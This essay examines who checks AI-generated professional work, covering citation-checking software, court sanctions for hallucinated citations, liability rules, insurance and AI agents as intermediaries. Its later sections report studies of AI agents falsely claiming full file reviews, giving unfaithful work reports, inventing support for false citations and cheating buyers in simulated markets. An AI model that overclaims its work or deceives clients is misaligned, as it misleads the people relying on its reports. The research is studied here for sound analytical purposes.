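False alarms determine how much work the software saves. In a report with four false citations out of 200, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch nearly all four but also flag about 32 genuine ones, so nine flags in ten would be wrong. That is a serious problem for a conference that rejects papers over fake references, but a consultancy only has to look up the 35 or so flagged citations, which costs about $530 instead of the $3,000 needed to check all 200.

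Searching databases made GPT-5.1 better at catching errors, but it still flagged almost half of the good references. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, and no database lists everything. A rule-based program combined with Claude avoided this, but the same researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its 99% result as an upper limit. The test consists mainly of machine-learning papers, whereas consultancies often cite government reports and web pages, which the databases may not include.

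Other checkers have similar gaps in their evidence. The program in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 citations known to be fabricated, but its developers did not measure false alarms. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 8 of 75 citations that an automated system had classed as hallucinated turned out to be real. *CiteAudit* (2026) warns that many checkers are proprietary, so outsiders can't reproduce their results.

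### Software that looks for misread sources

Misread sources may be more common than missing ones. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were unsupported by the sources it gave. A database lookup would not catch this kind of error, though newer models probably make it less often.

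When Verma replaced the whole case, models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. They did much worse when only the page was wrong, apparently because they accepted any text on the right topic. In one test, the cited page was supposed to contain a quotation about reading statements in context, but it described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a supporting sentence. It gave similar false assurances in about two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined, which would have made a lawyer who read only these explanations more confident in a false citation.

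Telling the models to check the exact page helped them catch more errors, but also made them reject more good citations. A simple text search would also have helped, because when GPT-5 missed an error in a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

A wrong page number is a narrower error than a misread judgment, since the cited case may still support the claim on another page. So these percentages may not match how often models catch misreadings in real reports. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

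Checkers also differ in what they count as support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five checkers on the same AI answers. The most lenient found about 3% of citations unsupported and the strictest about 18%, mostly because strict checkers rejected good citations. A firm may therefore report a 3% error rate only because it picked a lenient checker.

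Goo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using citations that people have already judged. Suppose a firm has 99 citations that it knows are unsupported, and software scores how well each source supports its claim. The firm sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, as long as it resembles the 99. A firm that moves from medical reports to tax advice therefore needs a new set of judged citations. The method also puts no limit on false alarms.

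### Why a second AI may repeat the first one's mistake

An AI from another company may miss errors made by the drafter's AI, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

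Suppose the drafter's AI has picked a wrong answer, and the checker's AI, which is right 90% of the time, answers the same question. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker's AI picks the same wrong answer about 3% of the time. But a model is more likely to get a question wrong if another model did. If the checker's AI gets half of the drafter's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it confirms 30% of the drafter's mistakes.

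Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it with a shared mistake.

Shared mistakes matter most when both models rely on what they learned in training. A model that compares a quotation with the real document has new evidence. The AI tool in *Cork v Smith* detected its error only once it had the real text of the rule. Verma's results show that having the right page is not always enough, so a person still needs to read the most important sources.

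### What firms do when checking gets cheaper

Cheap software can make checking worthwhile again. For the consultancy with the better AI, the $3,000 check was worth its cost only above an exposure probability of 16%. Suppose all of that AI's errors are missing or incorrect references, and the firm uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find them. Looking up the flagged citations costs about $490, so checking is worth its cost above an exposure probability of about 3%. At an exposure probability of 10%, the firm resumes checking, and the client's risk of a faulty report falls from 33% to about 3%.

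The effect on misread sources is less straightforward. Suppose the AI misreads one source in 100, and each misreading that is exposed costs the firm $60,000. The firm can pay a person $3,000 to read all 200 sources and catch 95% of the misreadings. Or it can use software that performs as well as GPT-5.4 did on legal briefs, and pay a person about $450 to read only the 30 or so sources the software flags.

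| | 3% chance of exposure | 8% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | Firm reads no sources | Firm reads every source |
| Client's risk of at least one misread source | 87% | 10% |
| With software | Firm reads only flagged sources | Firm reads only flagged sources |
| Client's risk of at least one misread source | 30% | 30% |

The software helps clients whose firms would otherwise have checked nothing, but triples the risk for clients whose firms would have read everything. At 8% exposure, reading the remaining 170 sources would cost the firm about $2,550 and save it only about $1,400. The client would still want the firm to read them if a misread source cost the client more than about $9,000.

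## Who pays when nobody checked: courts, professional duties and insurers

Software makes AI output easier to check, and the law sets much of the penalty for not checking it. When unchecked output harms a client, the client may bear the loss, or a court may shift it to the professional who relied on the output or to the company that built the AI. Who bears the loss affects who has a reason to prevent the harm.

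### Should the user or the developer pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as settling a lawsuit or taking it to trial. The risky option earns the expert more but sometimes harms the client. The expert can buy advice from an AI, which is right when the AI is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The expert can also pay for a check, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the AI reliable more often, but nobody outside the company sees how much.

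If the AI recommends the risky option, and the expert would otherwise follow that advice, a check is worth

*chance that the advice is a hallucination × chance that the check exposes it × loss avoided by playing safe*

In one of their examples, the risky option earns the expert 4. It goes wrong 30% of the time, and then the client loses 20 and the expert loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. If the expert has to compensate the client, taking the risk without useful advice earns 4 but loses 7.2 on average (30% of 24), so playing safe avoids an average net loss of 3.2. With an AI that is reliable half the time, about 42% of its recommendations to take the risk are hallucinations. The check is then worth about 1.07, or about five times its cost.

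If the developer has to compensate the client instead, the expert earns 4 by going ahead and risks only a loss of reputation worth 1.2 on average. Going ahead is profitable even if the expert knows that the advice was a hallucination, so the check can't change the decision and the expert skips it.

Making the developer pay has the different advantage of encouraging it to make the AI more accurate. Customers can't see how accurate the AI is, so the developer can't charge more for improving it. If users bear all the harm, the developer spends nothing on accuracy. A developer who has to pay damages keeps improving the AI until further accuracy would cost more than the damages it prevents.

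The table applies the formulas of De Chiara and colleagues to this example. The joint gain is what the expert and the developer earn together after paying for the harm.

| AI's accuracy before the developer invests | User liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | User checks; accuracy stays at 50%; joint gain 1.12 | User does not check; accuracy rises to 63%; joint gain 0.99 |
| 80% | User checks; accuracy stays at 80%; joint gain 2.04 | User does not check; accuracy rises to 89%; joint gain 2.19 |
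| 90% | User does not check; accuracy stays at 90%; joint gain 2.36 | User does not check; accuracy rises to 98%; joint gain 2.60 |

User liability gives the better result here until the AI's starting accuracy reaches about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that user liability can be better only where it gets the user to check. Once the AI is accurate enough that checking would waste money, developer liability is better because it still encourages the developer to improve the AI.

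Under developer liability, however, a more accurate AI can lead the expert to stop checking too early. Suppose the expert's reputational loss from a failure is 20 instead of 4. The expert then has some reason to check, but stops once the AI is more than 83% accurate, although checking remains worthwhile up to 96%. If the AI starts at 81.5%, a little investment brings it to just under 83%, the expert checks, and the client's chance of harm is 0.5%. If it starts at 81.6%, the same investment would take it past 83%, and the expert would stop checking. The developer then raises accuracy to 91% to limit its damages, but the client's chance of harm still rises to 1.4%, and the joint gain falls slightly. Both companies would do better if the developer promised to leave the AI a little less accurate, but no customer could tell whether it had kept the promise.

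A court could also excuse users from liability only if they had checked the AI's output. In the model, this rule leads to too much checking, some of it by experts who only want to shift the blame and would go ahead whatever they found. The rule also fails to encourage accuracy once the AI is good enough that nobody checks. The court would need evidence of the check, such as the records of supporting passages that a client can demand in a contract.

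De Chiara and colleagues assume that every harmed client receives full compensation, and the effect of user liability depends heavily on this assumption. In the first example, with an AI that is reliable half the time, the expert checks only if they expect to pay for at least 57% of the harm. If clients discover and prove only one case in ten, the expert expects to pay for about 10% and doesn't check, just as if somebody else were liable.

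In practice, liability usually falls on the user. McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI in Practice* that AI companies' terms typically exclude liability broadly, so a professional firm that relies on the output has little chance of recovering its losses from them. The incentive in the model then works only if somebody holds the firm to account.

### What a lawyer's signature promises

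Under Rule 11, which governs filings in US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI. The judge can penalise a breach even if nobody proves a loss, but the penalty can be no harsher than deterrence requires. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

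Using a reputable tool is no defence, even if the lawyer believes that it checks its own citations. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, describes a 2026 case in which a lawyer had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that even tools from trusted companies can make errors.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. It tells managing lawyers to set clear policies and says that the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task." That is sensible because a list of synonyms needs less checking than a list of precedents, but it lets a hurried lawyer decide that a light check was enough. The opinion is only guidance, and each state enforces its own rules.

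Some states are considering more specific rules. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that California's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would treat a signature as a statement that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

In England, the leading case is *Ayinde v Haringey* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), in which the High Court considered two matters together. In a housing claim against a London council, the claimant's barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other matter, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court ruled that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research. Under that rule, the lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* could not have excused themselves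 by saying the outline came from another firm.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* reports that the lawyers in *Ayinde* faced a costs order and referrals to their regulators, and that worse cases could lead to contempt proceedings or criminal charges. Later decisions have applied the duty in more detail. In *Elden*, a 2026 tax case, the tribunal ordered one side to attach the full judgment for every case cited in its next written argument, quote the judgments directly and sign a statement that it had checked each reference.

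Haynes Boone's *Gradient Descent Into Chaos* (2026) describes another decision, *Munir*, in which an immigration tribunal learned that solicitors had used ChatGPT to improve their advice emails. The tribunal said that a firm that puts client letters into such a tool breaches confidentiality and needs to tell its regulator. This gives solicitors a further reason to choose their tools carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet about using them.

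### What binds a consultant?

No equivalent rule covers a consultancy report. Anyone in Britain, the United States or Australia can call themselves a management consultant without a licence, so regulators have no licence to revoke. Consultants who are also chartered accountants must follow their profession's ethics code, which requires competence and due care. Since late 2024, the code has also required them to judge whether it is appropriate to rely on the output of technology. But a report team may include few accountants, and the code does not require anyone to open each source.

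Consultants have a general legal duty to use reasonable care. McNerlin and colleagues expect that blind reliance on AI would probably breach it, but note that the standard is still developing and will depend on the task, the user's expertise and how much harm an error could do. To enforce this duty, the client must sue and show that the carelessness caused a loss, whereas a judge who finds a fake case in a brief can sanction the lawyer without such proof.

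The difference depends on who reads the document as much as on the author's profession. Rule 11 does not apply to a lawyer's private memo about a merger. A consultant who gives expert evidence in court, however, may soon face a stricter rule than the lawyers. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed requiring experts to confirm that their reports identify and explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks. It preferred no new rule for written legal arguments, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. A consultant who wrote the same analysis for a client's private use would not have to make any declaration about AI.

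*Unreviewable Fluency*, a Recompound AI essay by a former Deloitte employee who now advises firms on AI, suggests that in private investment, flaws in an analysis show up years later as a poor return that nobody can trace to one memo.

### What courts have imposed

Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases had reached 2,334 decisions by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed and includes many cases that ended with a warning.

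Vaquill AI analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction, such as a referral for discipline. Another count found that 158 recorded an amount of money, so nearly three quarters recorded no monetary penalty. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, including the other side's legal fees.

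In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) describes the figures as a continuing crackdown, but her own numbers, which include people without lawyers, are more mixed.

| US decisions | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary penalty | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

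The share of cases with a penalty fell by half. Some of this decline is probably temporary, because courts often order an explanation first and decide on a penalty months later. Of 20 entries involving lawyers that Charlotin listed for late May 2026, five were still at the explanation stage and only two showed a fine or costs. But Langham's totals don't show that courts are punishing a larger share of offenders.

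Courts also treat similar conduct very differently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which one Seventh Circuit judge wanted to sanction a lawyer for what he called an "astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations, but his colleagues only reminded the lawyer to take care. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

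### Do sanctions deter?

The number of American decisions rose from 11 in 2023 to 524 in 2025, despite the publicity about *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers and the public also used AI far more over that period, so the rise doesn't by itself show that deterrence failed. If ten times as many people draft with AI and five times as many get caught, the average user has become more careful or has a better tool.

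Detection has improved too, because judges and opponents now know what to look for and courts have given opponents a reason to look. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeal court imposed a penalty of about $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because that side should have caught them. Decisions like this raise the probability that invented citations are exposed and, at first, the number of known cases.

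The count has begun to fall. Robert gives worldwide totals of 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the fall comes from delays in recording. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and late November, more than the fourth quarter's total so far, so about 30 or more of the additions were probably older decisions. But only a very large number of late additions would reverse the recent drop.

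Charlotin mainly credits better AI. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and found a less steady improvement. The share of fabricated citations fell from around 25% in the oldest models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Models released since late 2025 may well explain the fall in 2026, but these results can't confirm that.

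If better tools explain the fall, sanctions contributed little to it. The totals alone can't show whether sanctions work. A better test, which nobody has yet run, would compare courts that raised their penalties with similar courts that didn't, before and after the change.

The typical penalty may be too small to make checking worthwhile. The brief in *Lacey* had 27 citations, which would cost $405 to check at the earlier price of $15 each. Suppose the AI gets 2% of citations wrong, a check catches 95% of the errors, and the lawyer pays the median penalty of $3,000 if an error is exposed. Checking is then worth the cost if the chance of exposure is above about 34%, which is plausible in court. If the AI gets only 0.2% wrong, the penalty would have to be about $8,100 to justify checking, even if the court catches every error.

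Oregon's courts instead use a formula that sets a penalty for each infraction, according to ComplexDiscovery. This gives lawyers a reason to check the remaining citations even when they know one is wrong. But with the better AI, the fine would have to be about $7,900 per false citation to justify a $15 check, again assuming the court catches every false citation.

Fines are only part of a lawyer's penalty. AEI describes how a Massachusetts judge refused to let T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer, appear in a case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned him in 2025 for eight invented cases. Losing work this way may cost a lawyer far more than $8,100.

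Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the firms were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms are common, so these figures don't show that their lawyers are more careless. They do suggest that many of the errors didn't come from relying on colleagues, since a lawyer practising alone has none. Lack of time may be a more common cause, and Liu and colleagues found several lawyers who gave it as their reason.

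Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Such leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, which Pinsent Masons failed to do in *Cork v Smith*. But it also weakens the incentive to check, because a lawyer can skip the check and apologise if anyone notices. On balance the leniency is probably worthwhile, since a prompt admission can stop a court from relying on the false authority.

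### Why clients seldom recover the full loss

A fine goes to the court or to the other side, so a client who lost money through bad advice has to bring a separate claim. To win, the client usually has to prove that the professional was careless and that this caused the loss. Jackie Lacey, the client in *Lacey v. State Farm*, would have to show that an accurate brief would have won her the documents, and that the documents would have improved the outcome of her case.

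Consultancy clients can find it even harder to prove a loss. The Australian employment department might have struggled to prove any loss beyond the fee for the welfare report, because Deloitte maintained that the report's recommendations did not depend on the false references. A client who can't judge a report will also find it hard to prove what a better one would have recommended. If a consultancy recommends a new factory and the factory fails, the consultancy can blame the economy or the managers who built it.

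A limit on liability may reduce what a client recovers, even if the client proves the loss. Suppose a firm charges $100,000 for a report, an error in it costs the client $5 million, and the contract caps liability at twice the fee. The firm pays at most $200,000, or 4% of the harm. In the example from De Chiara and colleagues, checking was worthwhile for the expert only if the expert bore at least 57% of the harm, even if every error was discovered.

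Lawyers have less freedom than consultants to limit their liability. American ethics rules generally forbid lawyers to limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement. English solicitors cannot cap their liability below the amount of insurance their regulator requires. Consultants usually face no such rules when they negotiate with a business.

In Australia, a professional's liability can be capped without any negotiation with the client. Under professional standards legislation, associations of accountants, lawyers, engineers and others can apply for schemes that limit the damages their members have to pay. In return, members must hold insurance or assets up to the cap, and their associations must manage risks and discipline members. An association could therefore encourage checking by making it a condition of membership and inspecting members'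 work. The caps do not protect a professional who acts dishonestly, so falsely telling a client that somebody checked the citations is riskier than not checking them.

Without a cap on liability, one mistake in a small job could bankrupt a firm, and cautious firms might refuse the work or charge much more. A cap also makes it easier to buy insurance that covers the whole liability, so the client is more likely to receive what it is owed.

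Disclaimers have a similar effect when they make the reader responsible for checking, as the fine print in Deloitte's Wellington report did. Courts in many countries can refuse to enforce unreasonable terms, but they are more reluctant to do so for a large business that agreed to them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

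That sounds like developer liability in the model of De Chiara and colleagues, but it will seldom help the clients discussed here. Individuals can claim for their own losses, but companies can't. Individuals can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of acting on a bad forecast.

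A business that loses €2 million because its consultant relied on a hallucinated market study therefore can't use the Directive against the AI company. Nor can the consultant use it to recover a refund paid to the client. The Directive also excludes information as such from its definition of a product, so the report itself doesn't count as one. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic AI is in a much better position.

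The EU withdrew its plan for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in a wider range of claims. Business clients still have to rely on their contracts and on each country's ordinary negligence law, which mostly holds the professional responsible and protects the developer.

### Do insurers reward checking?

Professional firms buy insurance against claims from clients, so insurers often bear the loss, as McNerlin and colleagues point out. Insurance lets clients collect even from a small firm, but it also lowers the firm's own penalty for not checking AI output.

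The consultancy with the better AI, for example, faces a $60,000 penalty for an exposed error, made up of $20,000 in refunds and costs and $40,000 in lost business. If its insurance covers all but the first $5,000 of the refunds and costs, the penalty falls to $45,000. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error being exposed is above about 21%, compared with 16% without insurance. Insurance can't replace the lost business, and many lawyers' policies also exclude fines. Garner similarly points out that a sanctioned lawyer can't insure against damage to their reputation.

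An insurer could restore some of the incentive to check by charging less to firms that do. With exposure at 10%, the check saves the insurer about $470 per report in expected claims, so it could afford a discount of at most that amount. Even with the full discount, the $3,000 check would cost the firm $1,100 more than it gained from checking, the same shortfall as with no insurance.

The insurer would also have to know which firms check. Insurers have begun to ask about AI on their application forms, but a firm can truthfully answer that it has a policy requiring human review even if its staff ignore it. There is little public evidence that firms with better checks pay lower premiums. An insurer that inspected a sample of records each year would learn more than it could from any form, though it would have to spread the expense over many reports.

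Some insurers exclude AI instead. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for several kinds of policy including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so they matter less to a consultancy. In England, the minimum terms for solicitors' compulsory insurance leave insurers little room to refuse a client's claim because a solicitor used AI.

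A total exclusion gives a firm more to lose from its AI errors, since it has to pay for them itself. But the exclusion applies whether or not the firm checked the work, and it gives the firm a strong reason to call the error a human one. Clients would be better off if insurers covered AI-assisted work on condition that the firm kept a record of its checks. But if the record is missing and the insurer refuses to pay, the client has to collect from the firm, which may not have the money.

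## When the intermediary is an AI agent

Fines, refunds and lost business give a law firm or a consultancy some reason to check its work. An AI agent pays no fines and keeps no fees. It also doesn't get tired of reading citations or gain free time by skipping them, so the usual account of moral hazard doesn't describe the agent itself.

The company that runs an AI agent, its operator, usually pays for AI by the token (roughly, a word), and better models cost more per token. The client sees the answer but not which model wrote it or how much text the model worked through first. An operator on a fixed fee can save money by using a cheaper model or fewer tokens, just as the consultancy in the earlier example saved $3,000 by skipping a check.

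Developers can often choose the budget with a simple setting. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends low effort for high-volume work such as fast subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. The guide also warns that at low and medium effort, the model more often stops before finishing the work. Sometimes it lists the remaining work when it stops early, so the user can at least see what was not done.

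Training also shapes how an agent works. If graders rewarded a model for work that looked finished, it may keep producing such work even when nobody saves money by it.

### Paying for effort the client can't see

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) work out what an operator will do if the client pays it a share of the value of the result. The operator picks a model and a token budget, and the client sees neither. Quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then more and more slowly, towards a ceiling that depends on the model:

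*quality = ceiling × (1 − e^(−k × tokens))*

Here *k* measures how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. The operator buys tokens until the next one would cost more than it brings in. If the operator's share is too small, even the first token isn't worth buying. The share at which effort starts is

*threshold = cost per token ÷ (ceiling × k)*

and above it the operator delivers

*quality = ceiling × (1 − threshold ÷ share)*

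Offering the operator a larger share of the work's value gets the client better work but leaves the client a smaller fraction of that value. The client does best by offering a share equal to the square root of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.04 and work at the ceiling is worth $100, the best share is 0.20, and quality reaches 80% of the ceiling. The client pays $16 and keeps $64, while the operator spends $6.44 on tokens and keeps $9.56.

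An operator with two models will often use the cheaper one when the operator's share is low and switch to the better one above a certain share. Sreenivas and Larson tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They measured how the accuracy of several small models rose with the number of tokens and fitted their formula to the results, after adding an initial stretch in which a model uses tokens without producing an answer. For two Llama models on MATH, the fitted formula predicts that the operator switches at a share of about 0.37 and that accuracy then jumps from about 47% to 70%. A client who offers slightly less than this share would therefore get about a third fewer correct answers.

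Sreenivas and Larson then let a learning algorithm play the operator for 2,000 rounds without giving it the curves. It switched between the Llama models at a share of 0.41, and its switching points for other pairs were mostly within 10% to 15% of the predictions. A second algorithm, playing the client, found a share close to the best one. Large language models did less well as the operator: they generally moved to the better model as the share rose, but bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

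These tests show that an operator could find the most profitable mix of model and budget by trial and error, but not that commercial operators do this. Sreenivas and Larson also set the price of the better model themselves, in most cases at a level that would produce a switch.

The biggest problem with applying the model to a client who has hired an expert is its assumption that the client can see the quality of the work. That is reasonable for maths problems with known answers, but not for a legal memo. Suppose the client can judge only one job in ten and pays the full $20 for the other nine. Better work then raises the operator's pay in only one job in ten, so its share is effectively 0.02. That is below the threshold of 0.04, so the operator will spend as little as it can.

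Sreenivas and Larson consider a client who pays a fixed amount to measure the quality of every job. The best share stays the same, but the client stops buying if measuring costs more than the client gains from the work, which is $64 in this example. They also show that adding a flat fee to the share doesn't change the operator's effort.

### Adding a sub-agent

Sreenivas and Larson consider only one agent. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies their formulas to two. Suppose the agent passes the whole job to a sub-agent that belongs to another company and has the same threshold of 0.04. The first operator has to pay the second out of its own share of 0.20. If it offers a share *s*, it keeps

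*(0.20 − s) × (1 − 0.04 ÷ s)*

of the value of work at the ceiling. This is largest when *s* is the square root of 0.20 × 0.04, or about 0.09.

| | One agent | Agent and sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share offered to whoever does the work | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Spending on tokens | $6.44 | $3.22 |
| Quality, compared with the ceiling | 80% | 55% |
| Client pays | $16.00 | $11.06 |
| Client keeps | $64.00 | $44.22 |

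The calculation holds the client's offer, the price of tokens and the model's ceiling fixed. It also assumes that the first agent adds nothing to the work and that both the client and the first operator can see the work's quality. A client who knew about the sub-agent could offer more, but its best offer would be 0.25, which raises quality only to 60%. The client would have to give away the entire value of the work to get quality back to 80%.

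An operator that can do the job itself earns $9.56 by doing so and $6.11 by hiring this sub-agent, so it has no reason to subcontract. Subcontracting becomes profitable once the sub-agent's threshold falls below about 0.019, which means it does the same work for less than half the cost. At that point the client gets 69% quality instead of 80%. Quality doesn't return to 80% until the sub-agent costs a fifth as much as the first agent. Between these two cost levels, subcontracting earns the operator more but gives the client worse work.

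The loss occurs because two companies each keep a margin. An agent that starts subagents on its own operator's account avoids this loss, because one company pays for all the tokens and receives the whole share.

### AI buyers and sellers in a market for credence goods

Clients who can't judge quality may also have AI agents buy for them. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides of the market. They copied the market from the laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which liability helped people much more than verifiability did.

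Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the sellers knew which. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. The small treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while the large treatment cost 6 and solved both. Some markets had no rules. In others, buyers could see which treatment they had received, or sellers had to solve the problem.

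Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' instructions. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' combined earnings.

In one-round markets with no rules, sellers given no objective always planned to provide the small treatment and charge for the large one, behaving just like sellers instructed to maximise their own earnings. Buyers avoided all sellers except those maximising combined earnings, whose prices were very low. Liability brought every buyer into the market whatever the sellers' instructions, although the selfish sellers still overcharged.

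Other markets ran for 16 rounds. Prices fell and most buyers started buying, but selfish sellers kept cheating them. The table compares these markets with the human experiment, using the version in which buyers couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

| Sellers | Big problems given the small treatment, no rules | Efficiency, no rules | Big problems given the small treatment, treatment visible | Efficiency, treatment visible |
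|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 47% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 50% | 97% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 89% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, combined earnings | 6% | 87% | 3% | 95% |

Making the treatment visible raised efficiency among humans but lowered it in three of the four groups of AI agents. The AI buyers paid attention mainly to the price, not to which treatment earned the seller more. In markets without rules, letting AI buyers recognise individual sellers raised efficiency from 47% to 78% when sellers had no objective, but lowered it from 50% to 19% when sellers were maximising their own earnings.

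The sellers' instructions made more difference than visibility or reputation. But the operator writes the instructions, and the client usually can't read them. Without rules, an operator would have little reason to ask for fairness, because sellers told to be fair roughly broke even and those told to maximise combined earnings lost 0.8 per round, while sellers given no objective earned 2.0. When buyers could see the treatment, the fair sellers earned the most, at 0.85 per round, compared with 0.69 for sellers with no objective and 0.54 for selfish ones.

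This is a good argument for letting buyers see the treatment, even though it didn't make selfish sellers honest. But all the sellers in a market had the same instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether a single selfish seller would earn more among fair competitors. Erlei and Meub also told the agents to act as participants in an experiment and find a strategy. Agents told this may treat cheating as a legitimate move in a game, and behave differently when selling a real service.

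### Claims of work that nobody did

A consultancy can skip a check and not mention it, but an AI agent normally ends a job with a written report of what it has done, and the client or the next agent often has little other information about the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such reports by giving 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of billing software, and asking each agent to state what its review had covered.

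All the files for a job fit within the model's context window. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. The agents still left at least one file unread in 68% of the 1,140 runs. The table shows what five of the models reported in those cases.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those, falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
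|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in each set. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had warned their users.

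These rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they adjusted the jobs mostly using Claude Opus models. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They examined 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

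Yang and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent found this only after the user complained.

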